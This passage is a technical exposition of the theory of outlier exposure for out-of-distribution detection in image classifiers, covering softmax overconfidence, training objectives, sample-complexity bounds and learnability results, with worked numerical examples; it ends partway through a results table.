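# Theoretical analysis of outlier exposure for out-of-distribution detection

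## The detection problem, outlier exposure and the terms of the theory

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a trained classifier is given inputs from a different source than its training data. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes, but in use it also receives inputs that belong to none of them, such as a photograph of a tattoo given to a network that grades skin lesions. Outlier exposure is a training method for this task. It adds a large collection of unrelated examples to the ordinary training data and trains the classifier to have low confidence on the unrelated examples, in the hope that confidence will also drop on other kinds of unfamiliar input. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) gave the method its name and best-known form. The theory of the method concerns how many examples training needs and how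 much detection worsens when the unrelated examples differ from the unfamiliar inputs the classifier later receives.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A neural classifier with K classes computes K real numbers, called logits, for each input. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. Since the probabilities sum to one over the known classes, no output stands for "none of these". The sensible output for an input outside these classes would be the uniform distribution, 1/K on every class, but ordinary training does not encourage it because the loss depends only on outputs for training inputs.

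The exponential also magnifies small differences. With ten classes, a logit that exceeds the other nine by 5 gives a confidence of 94%, and a lead of 7 gives 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common family, can give arbitrarily high confidence on such inputs. A ReLU network sets negative values to zero between its layers, which makes it piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor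 α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one of them and stays there. From then on each logit changes linearly with α, the logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, and the probability of its class tends to 1. This holds for almost every x, provided that no region gives two classes the same linear part, a condition that a normally trained network will almost always meet.

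The theorem assumes that inputs can be scaled without limit, but the pixel values of photographs must lie between 0 and 1. The construction still works surprisingly well within that range. Hein and colleagues worked with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence (the median factor was 8.1) and then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. The network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the resulting images. The effect is milder on real photographs. The same network had a mean confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which show none of its ten classes.

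*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) corrects overconfidence far from the training data by changing the architecture to include an extra class whose probability provably dominates there. Images of house numbers occupy the same pixel range as the training images, so the guarantee is of little use against them.

### Three distributions, a score and a threshold

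A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 should handle inputs from the distribution behind that dataset, D_in, which are called in-distribution (ID). It may later encounter unexpected inputs from another distribution, D_out, such as the house numbers in the SVHN dataset. These are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Whoever trains the classifier does not know D_out, but can obtain a third distribution, D_aux, as a stand-in. Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures from the web, after removing every picture that also appears in CIFAR. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, reserve the term "auxiliary outliers" for such training examples and "OOD data" for the unknown inputs at test time. This distinction matters because most of the theory is about the difference between the two.

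Even stand-in outlier data can be hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines by their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but varied recordings of defective ones are scarce because defects are rare.

A detector is a rule that accepts an input as ID or rejects it as OOD. It almost always computes a score S(x) and accepts x when S(x) is at least some threshold τ. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score as a baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's confidence. This can work even when the classifier is overconfident, because only the ordering of scores matters. A confidence of 80% on house numbers is far too high as a probability, but it is still lower than 94.9%.

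Two measures of a detector recur throughout the literature. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, and FPR95 is that share when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Suppose the two lowest scores among twenty CIFAR-10 test images are 0.52 and 0.61. A threshold of 0.61 accepts nineteen of them, or 95%. Ten images of house numbers score 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.72, 0.88 and 0.97. Three of them reach the threshold, so FPR95 is 30%. Setting the threshold requires only ID images, but measuring the error also requires examples of D_out, which are missing in real use.

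AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. For example, ID scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.61 and OOD scores of 0.72 and 0.50 form six pairs. The ID score is higher in five of them, so AUROC is 83%. A score that does not help distinguish ID from OOD inputs has an AUROC of 50%.

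### The objective of 2018

Write f_k(x) for the probability that the classifier gives to class k. For classification with the MSP score, Hendrycks and colleagues minimised

(average over ID examples of −ln f_y(x)) + λ · (average over auxiliary outliers of H(U; f(x))),

where y is the correct class. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of classification. In the second, U is the uniform distribution and H(U; f(x)) = −(1/K) Σ_k ln f_k(x) is the cross-entropy between it and the prediction. The weight λ was 0.5 in their image experiments.

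With ten classes, a uniform prediction has ln(0.1) in every term, so H = ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the smallest possible value. A prediction with 0.99 on one class and the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other nine has H = −(1/10)(ln 0.99 + 9 ln 0.00111) ≈ 6.12. Multiplying by λ = 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.15 for the uniform prediction and 3.06 for the confident one. The derivative of H with respect to the k-th logit is f_k(x) − 1/K, which for the confident prediction is 0.89 for the favoured class and about −0.10 for each of the others. A training step on the penalty therefore lowers the high logit and raises the other nine, and the gradient is zero when the prediction is uniform.

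Hendrycks and colleagues applied this to an already trained CIFAR-10 network for ten more passes through the ID data. With house numbers as the OOD data, AUROC rose from 91.8% to 98.4%, while classification error rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. They chose λ using artificial anomalies such as noise and scrambled photographs rather than the test distributions, so the improvement on house numbers shows transfer from D_aux to a different D_out. The improvement was smaller for OOD inputs that look more like CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes, AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%. The number of outliers mattered little at this scale. The experiments often used about 1% of the web images, and training with 50,000 of them worked almost as well.

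They computed FPR95 with OOD inputs as the positive class, so the drop they report for house numbers, from 28.8% to 4.8%, is in the share of CIFAR-10 images falsely rejected when the detector catches 95% of the house numbers. The choice of positive class changes FPR95 but not AUROC. With ID inputs as the positive class, as in the definition above, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports an FPR95 for house numbers of 48.5% without outlier exposure and 4.4% with it.

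Liu and colleagues also proposed a variant that replaces MSP with an energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, and trains it to be high on ID data and low on auxiliary outliers. The energy score retains the overall size of the logits, which the softmax cancels. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, instead give the classifier a (K+1)th class for outliers and use its probability to detect OOD inputs. The choice between a flat prediction and an extra class may make little difference, given a suitable score. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports a mean AUROC of 90.24% for the first and 90.23% for the second in its CIFAR-100 experiments.

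*AOE* (2026) argues that the uniform target shrinks the margins between predictions too much, and labels the outliers with softened versions of the network's own predictions instead. By its own account, the advantage fades when the outliers have little to do with the ID classes, because the softened labels are then nearly uniform. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) observes that most successors still act on the network's outputs, then turns to the network's internal features.

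### Risk and the number of examples

In statistical learning theory, a loss assigns each prediction a number that is larger for worse predictions, and a classifier's risk is its expected loss under a given distribution. A classifier f therefore has an ID risk R_in(f), an auxiliary risk R_aux(f) and an OOD risk R_out(f). In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) aim to make R_in(f) + λR_out(f) small, where R_in uses the classification loss and R_out uses the outlier-exposure penalty.

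The OOD risk R_out depends on the choice of loss. If the loss is 1 for an accepted OOD input and 0 for a rejected one, R_out is the false positive rate. If the loss is the 2018 outlier exposure penalty, R_out is at least ln K, and showing that a low value implies a low false positive rate requires a further argument about the score and the threshold. Some theorems in this field bound R_out under the first loss, and others bound it under the second.

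A learner cannot compute R_out or the exact value of R_in. It has a sample of ID examples and a sample of auxiliary outliers, and it picks the f with the smallest average loss on them. This is empirical risk minimisation, and the set from which the learner picks f is the hypothesis class, for example all settings of the weights in a given network. Without the outliers, the learner could minimise only the ID average, and detection would be learnable only under strong conditions. Even with outliers, the average loss differs from the true objective because it is computed on a sample and because D_aux differs from D_out. More examples reduce the sampling error but not the difference between the two distributions.

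Sample complexity is the number of examples m that suffices for the learner's rule to have a risk of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. As a simple example, suppose the hypothesis class contains 1,000 detectors, each a fixed rule for accepting or rejecting images. The examples come from an even mixture of D_in and D_aux, each example is labeled with its source, and one of the 1,000 rules makes no mistakes on this mixture. The learner returns any rule that is right on the whole sample.

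A rule with risk above ε gets a single random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than 1,000 such bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives the sample is below 1,000·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln 1000 + ln(1/δ)).

For ε = δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 20 × (6.91 + 3.00) = 198.1, so 199 examples are enough. Velegkas (2018) gives the same bound for a general finite class H as ln(|H|/δ)/ε, rounded up. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the class size, so going from a thousand rules to a million raises it from 199 to just 337. Reducing ε to 0.01 with a thousand rules raises it to 991.

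Without the assumption of a perfect rule, the learner can aim only to come within ε of the best rule in the class, and a standard bound for losses between 0 and 1 gives a sample size of (2/ε²) ln((|H| + 1)/δ). With the same 1,000 rules and the same ε and δ, that is 7,924 examples, about forty times as many as with the assumption.

Neural networks form infinite classes, for which ln |H| is useless, as the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* points out, so other measures of richness replace it. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random signs. Each example is assigned +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and the complexity is the best correlation that any rule in the class achieves with the flips, averaged over flips. It is 0 for a class with a single rule and 1 for a class that can reproduce every pattern of signs, in which case a good fit to the sample is no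 evidence of a good fit to new data. Wang and colleagues use a covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain the whole class. It in effect counts the rules after merging near-duplicates. If the class has a single parameter between 0 and 1, and moving it by t changes the loss by at most t, ten balls of radius 0.05 are enough. With p such parameters, and t the largest movement in any of them, 10^p balls are enough, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to p.

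### Why the guarantee stops at the auxiliary outliers

Boyd-Graber's *Introduction to Machine Learning* defines learnability by a guarantee for the distribution that supplies the sample. For the 1,000 detectors, that distribution is the mixture of CIFAR-10 and web images. A risk of at most 5% on an even mixture means an error of at most 10% on each half, so the 199 examples give a guarantee for both D_in and D_aux.

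The 199 examples give no guarantee about house numbers. Suppose that D_aux contains no house numbers, and that two of the 1,000 rules agree on every CIFAR-10 image and every web image, but the first rejects all house numbers and the second accepts them all. If the first is perfect on the mixture, so is the second, and no sample can distinguish them, however large. The learner may return either, so its false positive rate on house numbers could be 0% or 100%. Including a few house numbers in D_aux may not be enough to rule out the second rule. If they make up 1% of the web images, that rule errs on 0.5% of the mixture, well within the tolerance of 5%, and has a 37% chance of classifying all 199 examples correctly. Any bound on R_out therefore needs an extra assumption that relates D_out to D_aux, such as a limit on the distance between them.

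Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for low confidence on smoothed random noise, using the noise as D_aux. The network's mean confidence on fresh noise of that kind was 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes. The training also improved detection of house numbers, lowering mean confidence from 80.0% to 32.7% and FPR95 from 78.3% to 14.6%. It did not improve detection of CIFAR-100 images, where mean confidence barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%, and FPR95 went from 71.5% to 72.0%.

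## When detection can be learned from in-distribution data alone

A learner without auxiliary outliers has no examples of what to reject. It needs some assumption about D_out, just as a learner with outliers needs one that connects D_aux to D_out. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) investigates which assumptions are necessary and which are sufficient. The longer *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory from risk to AUROC. Both papers prove their theorems for training without OOD data, because the authors consider access to such data a strong assumption.

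### Learnability over a domain space

A domain, in this theory, is a pair (D_in, D_out) together with the share α of inputs in use that are OOD. A domain space is a set of domains that the learner must be ready for. The learner knows the space but not which domain it faces. It receives n labeled ID examples and returns a rule h from its hypothesis class, which gives each input one of the K class labels or an extra label that means OOD. The risk of the rule is

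R_α(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h).

If every error has a loss of 1, R_in is the share of ID inputs that the rule misclassifies or rejects, and R_out is the false positive rate. A rule with R_in = 0.04 and R_out = 0.30 has a risk of 0.066 when 10% of inputs are OOD.

Detection is learnable over the space if there is one algorithm A, and one sequence ε(n) that decreases to zero, such that

E[R_α(A(S))] − inf_h R_α(h) ≤ ε(n)

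for every domain in the space. Here A(S) is the rule that the algorithm returns for a sample S of n ID examples, E is the average over such samples, and inf_h is the lowest risk that rules in the class can reach or approach. A bound on the average also gives a bound with high probability. If the average excess risk is at most 0.0025, it exceeds 0.05 in at most 5% of samples, by Markov's inequality.

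ID examples carry no information about α, so Fang and colleagues also define a stronger version, in which the same algorithm must satisfy the inequality for every α from 0 to 1. They prove that the two versions are equivalent when the space includes each of its pairs at every share α below 1, and they work with such spaces.

### The linear condition

Their main necessary condition concerns how the best achievable risk depends on α. If detection is learnable, then for every domain and every α

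inf_h R_α(h) = (1 − α)·inf_h R_in(h) + α·inf_h R_out(h).

The algorithm never observes α, so for a given D_in and D_out its expected R_in and R_out don't depend on α, and its expected risk is a straight line in α. As n grows, these lines must converge to the best achievable risk at every α. Since a limit of straight lines is also a straight line, the best achievable risk must be one too.

When ID and OOD data overlap, the best achievable risk may not be linear in α. Let D_in be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and D_out uniform on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, and let the class contain every accept-or-reject rule. Accepting everything gives R_in = 0 and rejecting everything gives R_out = 0, so the right-hand side of the condition is 0 for every α. Half of each distribution lies between 0.5 and 1. Accepting that interval adds α/2 to the risk and rejecting it adds (1 − α)/2, so the best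 risk is the smaller of the two, which rises to 0.25 at α = 0.5 and then falls. A learner that accepts the overlap has a risk of 0.45 when α = 0.9, although the best possible is 0.05. One that rejects it does equally badly when α = 0.1. A learner that knew α could avoid this problem.

Fang and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation with ten ID classes and a detector based on the energy score. The detector's risk was a straight line in α with 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 ID examples. The best achievable risk was also a straight line when ID and OOD data did not overlap, but it was a bent line when they did.

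Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the space contains even one overlapping pair for which the class of detectors can bring R_in and R_out to zero separately. Over the space of all domains, detection is not learnable for any class that contains at least two different detectors. With a single ID class, each risk is easy to bring to zero separately, as in the example. With several ID classes that overlap one another, R_in cannot reach zero, and Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is then learnable in some special cases despite overlap with D_out.

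AUROC does not depend on α, but mixtures of OOD distributions lead to a similar condition. If one D_in can occur with two OOD distributions, the best AUROC on a mixture of the two must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs on each. Suppose D_in gives input a or input b with equal probability. If D_out always gives a, the best ranking puts b above a and has an AUROC of 75%, counting ties as half. If D_out always gives b, the opposite ranking also reaches 75%. An even mixture of these OOD distributions is identical to D_in, so every ranking has an AUROC of 50% on it, rather than the 75% the condition requires.

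### Two domains with the same training data

Even when ID and OOD data don't overlap, the class may contain rules that a learner cannot distinguish using any training sample. Suppose D_in is the distribution of CIFAR-10 images and the class contains only two rules, both of which accept every such image. Rule A rejects house numbers and accepts photographs of textures, while Rule B does the opposite. D_out consists of house numbers in one domain and textures in the other.

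The training samples have the same distribution in both domains, so the learner returns rule A with the same probability q in both. The learner's expected false positive rate is 1 − q on house numbers and q on textures, so at least one is 50% or more. The class contains a perfect rule for each domain, so the excess risk is at least α/2 in one of them, for any number of ID examples. Each domain on its own satisfies the linear condition, so the condition is not sufficient once the space contains several OOD distributions.

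A third rule that rejects both house numbers and textures would solve the problem. Fang and colleagues' compatibility condition requires such a rule in general: for each D_in and each ε > 0, the class must contain a single rule that comes within ε of the lowest R_in and, for every D_out that the space pairs with that D_in, within ε of the lowest R_out.

This requirement is hard to meet if the space contains all separated pairs, meaning those with disjoint supports. The support of a distribution is the set of points around which every neighbourhood has positive probability. The main impossibility theorem for this space uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in a class can accept and reject in every combination. Rules that accept a single interval on a line have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of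 three points without the middle one. Detection is not learnable over all separated pairs if the class has finite VC dimension, every input is rejected by at least one rule, and there is no limit on the number of inputs that a rule can accept.

The interval rules show why. Let D_in be uniform on two stretches, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and let D_out lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Accepting everything from 0 to 3 gives R_in = 0, and an empty interval gives R_out = 0, but no interval achieves both. With α = 0.5, the lowest possible risk is 0.25, reached by accepting one ID stretch and rejecting the other. The linear condition fails because it would require a minimum risk of 0.

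In ordinary supervised classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension, so the theorem applies to them. For AUROC, Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for ranking functions that can rank any chosen input last. If these functions' pairwise comparisons of inputs have finite VC dimension d, detection is not learnable over all separated pairs once there are at least (28d + 14)·log(14d + 7) possible inputs.

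### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Limiting the number of possible inputs can make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues consider one ID class, finitely many inputs, and a hypothesis class that contains the rule "accept everything" and, for each input, at least one rule that rejects it. They prove that detection is then learnable over all separated pairs if and only if the hypothesis class contains every possible rule, except perhaps "reject everything". For 20 possible inputs, that already means at least 1,048,575 rules. For fully connected ReLU networks, and for detectors that apply a threshold to the MSP or energy score of such networks, some architecture makes detection learnable over all separated pairs if and only if the number of inputs is finite. Any larger network then works too. Digital images technically satisfy this condition, but the CIFAR format alone allows 256^3072,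 or about 10^7398, possible images.

A second result restricts D_in instead. If the inputs are bounded and the space contains only finitely many ID distributions, compatibility is necessary and sufficient for learnability, even when each D_in occurs with infinitely many OOD distributions. The excess risk can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n. Fang and colleagues motivate this case by noting that researchers have only finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, the theorem assumes finitely many distributions, and a dataset is only a sample from a distribution. Under that assumption, the learner only has to identify which of the possible ID distributions produced its sample.

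The third result requires the density of the even mixture of D_in and D_out, relative to a fixed finite measure, to lie between 1/b and b throughout the input space. If the hypothesis class also contains a perfect rule for every domain and has a finite Natarajan dimension, the multiclass counterpart of VC dimension, detection is learnable at nearly the same 1/√n rate. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 10, D_in is uniform from 0 to 1, and D_out is uniform from 1 to 10. The mixture has density 0.5 where the ID data lies and 1/18 elsewhere, so b = 18 is allowed. A D_out concentrated between 2 and 2.01 would violate both limits, since the mixture would have density 50 there and zero over most of the range. The result depends largely on the lower limit, which guarantees that any region without ID data contains OOD data, so the learner can infer where D_out is from the absence of ID examples.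 There is no such guarantee when the OOD distribution contains only house numbers.

The assumption closest to common benchmarks is that the supports of D_in and D_out are more than some distance τ apart. Fang and colleagues use it to describe tasks such as telling CIFAR-10 photographs from handwritten digits. They report that detection is then learnable with a suitable hypothesis class if the input space is compact (closed and bounded, for finite-dimensional inputs) and the ID classes are learnable. A detector based on distances to the nearest training examples achieves this. They leave the question open for harder tasks, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the distributions may overlap.

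### Sample sizes that depend on the distribution

The definition of learnability requires one rate ε(n) for all domains. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) calls this uniform learnability and compares it with a weaker notion, non-uniform learnability. Under uniform learnability, N(ε, δ) ID examples are enough in every domain to come within ε of the best risk with probability at least 1 − δ. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must give the same guarantee when it stops, and it must stop with probability 1, but the number of examples can depend on the domain and need not have a common bound.

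They ignore the ID class labels and allow every possible rule. Neither choice matters much when the supports are disjoint. For instance, one can combine a learnable detector with a learnable classifier by training each to half the permitted error and half the permitted failure probability, then classifying the inputs the detector accepts.

Their basic method is very cautious. It considers all domains in the space whose ID support contains the whole sample, and accepts an input only if it lies outside the OOD support of every one of them. The true domain is among them, so the false positive rate is always zero, and the only question is how many ID inputs the rule rejects. Take a sample of three points on a line, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9:

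- If the learner knows that the ID support is an interval disjoint from the OOD support, it accepts everything from 0.2 to 0.9.
- If it knows only that the two supports are more than 0.1 apart, it accepts everything within 0.1 of a sample point.
- If it knows only that they are disjoint, it accepts just the three points themselves.

In the last case, no method can work when D_in is continuous. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that over all pairs with disjoint supports, every learner has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) in some domain. Suppose a learner has expected risk at most λ in every domain and is run on a D_in that is uniform from 0 to 1. For any point y in that range, we can build another domain by removing a sliver around y from the ID support, moving its probability to the point 3, and letting D_out always give y. If the sliver has width 0.000001, there is a 99.9% chance that the change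 doesn't affect a sample of 1,000 examples, in which case the learner behaves as it did before.

A learner that accepts y with probability p now has a risk of at least αp, so p can be at most about λ/α. This holds for every y, so the learner accepts at most a share λ/α of ID inputs under the original uniform D_in. Its risk there is at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). This cannot exceed λ, so λ must be at least α(1 − α). When 10% of inputs are OOD, this lower bound is 0.09, barely below the 0.10 risk of accepting everything. The same bound applies to non-uniform learners, because they too must stop after finitely many examples, and the sliver can be made narrow enough for those examples to miss it.

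Garov and Chaudhuri then add assumptions one at a time. In this table, "bounded" means the learner knows an upper limit on the diameter of the ID support. The two rows on convex supports apply to inputs with at least two dimensions.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | If bounded |
| Disjoint supports, Hölder-continuous ID or OOD density | Yes | If bounded |
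| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | No | No |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, D_in has a density | Yes | No, even if bounded |

Instead of a gap between the supports, a learner can rely on one of the two densities being Hölder-continuous. A density f is Hölder-continuous if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ for constants C and γ, which the learner must know. The OOD density is zero at every ID point, so if it is Hölder-continuous, it must be small nearby. With C = γ = 1, it is at most 0.01 within a distance of 0.01 from any ID point. If the ID data lie between 0 and 1, the learner can divide that range into cells of width 0.01 and accept those that contain a training example, and its false positive rate will be at most 1%. If the ID density is Hölder-continuous instead, it must be small near any OOD point, so the learner accepts only cells with enough examples.

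Convexity means that the ID support contains the straight line between any two of its points. The learner can safely accept the convex hull of its sample, the smallest convex set that contains it. On a line, a single sample size works for every D_in. This can fail in a plane, where D_in may spread 99% of its probability over a circle and put 1% inside. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it contains at most 1% of the ID probability. If D_in has a density, it cannot put probability exactly on the circle, and the hull eventually covers nearly all of it. But the probability can lie arbitrarily close to the circle, so no single sample size works for every such D_in.

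### The no-free-lunch theorem and a false conjecture

Many of the negative results on uniform learnability come from a no-free-lunch theorem. Garov and Chaudhuri say that a domain space shatters a set of inputs if, for every division of the set into two parts, some domain has one part only in its ID support and the other only in its OOD support. The theorem applies to spaces that contain, for each of their domains, every other domain with the same two supports. If such a space shatters arbitrarily large finite sets, detection is not uniformly learnable over it.

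For the proof, take a learner that uses 1,000 examples and a shattered set of 3,000 inputs. Let D_in be uniform on 2,000 of these inputs, chosen at random, and let D_out be uniform on the other 1,000. The sample contains at most 1,000 of the ID inputs, so at least 1,000 are unseen, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the 1,000 OOD inputs. Rejecting all unseen inputs gives a risk of at least (1 − α)/2, and accepting them all gives a risk of α. The expected risk is therefore at least the smaller of these two values. The same argument works for any sample size if the shattered set is three times as large.

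This is why a gap of τ does not give uniform learnability without a bound on the ID support. On an unbounded line, the points 2τ, 4τ, 6τ and so on can be ID or OOD in any combination and still be more than τ apart. For the same reason, the result for finite input spaces has little practical use. The space of all separated pairs shatters the entire set of 10^7398 possible CIFAR-sized images, so even 10^7397 examples would not be enough in the worst case.

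Garov and Chaudhuri used a similar construction to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that compatibility is enough for detection to be learnable whenever the class is learnable in ordinary supervised classification. They state the conjecture with a weaker premise, in which the good rule can differ between domains with the same D_in, but one of their examples also satisfies the original compatibility condition.

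In that example the inputs are whole numbers. D_in gives probability 1/n to each number from 1 to n except one, m, and spreads the remaining 1/n over numbers above n. D_out always gives m. The class contains the rules that accept every number but one, and has VC dimension 1. Each D_in occurs with only one D_out, and the rule that rejects only m is perfect for that domain, so compatibility holds. If n is 2,000 and the learner gets 999 examples, at least 1,001 of the first 2,000 numbers do not appear in the sample. If m was chosen at random, each of these is equally likely to be m, so a learner restricted to this class must guess, and its expected false positive rate is at least 99.9%. A larger sample does not help, because the space also contains domains with larger n.

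### The cost of covering the in-distribution data

When the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart, we can calculate an explicit sample size. Suppose the ID data lie between 0 and 1 and all OOD data are more than τ = 0.1 from the ID support. The learner accepts any input within 0.1 of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, so only R_in matters.

Divide the interval into M = 10 cells of width 0.1. One example in a cell is enough for the learner to accept the whole cell. Cells with an ID probability below ε/M can be ignored, because together they contain less than ε. The rest follows the earlier calculation for 1,000 rules, with M cells in place of the rules and ε/M in place of ε. The probability that N examples miss any of the other cells is at most M·e^(−εN/M), which is no more than δ if

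N ≥ (M/ε) ln(M/δ).

With ε = δ = 0.05, this is (10/0.05) ln(10/0.05) = 200 × 5.30, or about 1,060 examples. The number is the same for every D_in on the interval, as uniform learnability requires.

If the learner does not know the range of the ID data, it can estimate it first. Garov and Chaudhuri show that (2/ε) ln(2/δ) examples, here 148, suffice to find a range around the first example that contains all but ε/2 of the ID probability, with a failure probability of at most δ/2. The learner then covers that range using the remaining ε/2 of error and δ/2 of failure probability. If the farthest example is 0.9 away from the first, the range has length 1.8 and covering it takes about 4,700 examples. If the farthest is 50 away, covering the range takes about 424,000. Learnability here is non-uniform because the learner finds out how many examples it needs only after it has estimated the range.

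The number of dimensions matters far more than the range. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, a cell must have a diagonal of at most 0.1 for one example to cover it, so its side can be at most 0.1/√10 ≈ 0.032. The cube then contains about 10^15 cells, and the formula gives nearly 10^18 examples. The covering argument may overestimate how many examples are needed, but every method needs a very large number in the worst case. A grid with spacing 0.11 places 10^10 points in the cube, all more than 0.1 apart, so the domain space shatters them. By the no-free-lunch argument, a learner with 3.3 billion examples still has an expected risk of at least 0.25 in some domain when half the inputs are OOD.

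Detection may be much easier on real data. If D_in lay along a single edge of the cube, only 32 cells would contain ID data, and about 4,100 examples would cover them. Garov and Chaudhuri also point out that their theory concerns the worst domain in the space, whereas nobody chooses the OOD data in a benchmark to defeat a particular detector. They suspect that an average-case analysis would be more favourable.

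Still, one reason to want auxiliary outliers is the number of examples that covering requires. A learner with only ID data must cover the whole region it should accept. Adding outliers lets it look instead for a simple rule that separates the two groups. In the earlier case, 199 examples were enough to choose among 1,000 rules in any number of dimensions.

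## What a detector trained on outliers estimates, and what the outliers add

With unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, the best prediction under outlier exposure has an exact formula. The formula compares D_in with D_aux at each input and does not involve D_out.

### The optimal prediction

Write p_in(x) and p_aux(x) for the densities of D_in and D_aux at input x, and p(k|x) for the probability that an ID input x belongs to class k. A network that can represent any function can choose its prediction at each input separately, so we only need to minimise what a single x contributes to the objective:

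−Σ_k [p_in(x)·p(k|x) + λ·p_aux(x)/K]·ln f_k(x).

The bracket is a weight for class k. The predictions must sum to one, and under that constraint the sum is smallest when each f_k(x) is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to p_in(x) + λ·p_aux(x), so the optimal prediction is

f*_k(x) = [p_in(x)·p(k|x) + λ·p_aux(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ·p_aux(x)].

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove an equivalent formula in which the prediction is a weighted average of p(k|x) and 1/K. The weight on p(k|x) is the probability that x is an ID input rather than an auxiliary outlier.

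The confidence therefore depends on the ratio r = p_in(x)/p_aux(x). With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and an image whose class is certain, the confidence is (r + 0.05)/(r + 0.5). This gives 0.96 when r is 10, 0.70 when r is 1 and 0.25 when r is 0.1. Where only outliers occur, r is 0 and the confidence is 0.10, the uniform prediction.

Where both densities are zero, x contributes nothing to the objective whatever the network predicts, so the objective does not determine the prediction. This is the case for house numbers if neither D_in nor D_aux contains any. A real network's prediction there depends on its architecture and training. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend a D_aux with some probability everywhere. Replacing 1% of the web images with uniform noise would technically achieve this, and the optimal confidence on house numbers would then be 10%. But a finite sample of noise images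 contains nothing that resembles a house number, so in practice detection would still depend on how the network generalises.

### One ratio behind several methods

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score orders the inputs, so Bitterwolf and colleagues compare methods by their optimal rankings. Let g(x) = p_in(x)/(p_in(x) + λ·p_aux(x)), which increases with the ratio r. A binary discriminator trained only to tell ID examples from auxiliary outliers ranks inputs by g. The energy score after training on outliers gives the same ranking, and the probability of an extra outlier class gives the reverse ranking. The confidence after outlier exposure is 1/K + g(x)·(c(x) − 1/K), where c(x) is the largest of the class probabilities p(k|x), so it also depends on how clearly x belongs to one class.

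Their experiments show what the class information contributes. This table gives FPR95 in percent for CIFAR-10 networks, with OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as D_aux:

| Method and score | Optimal ranking | OpenImages | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | c | 63.71 | 47.87 | 60.43 |
| Separate binary discriminator | g | 0.00 | 6.21 | 83.79 |
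| Energy score with outliers | g | 1.44 | 10.39 | 65.60 |
| Extra class, its probability | g | 0.05 | 2.36 | 72.00 |
| Extra class, largest ordinary probability | g·c | 1.65 | 7.51 | 55.16 |
| Outlier exposure, confidence | 1/K + g·(c − 1/K) | 3.46 | 9.58 | 54.05 |

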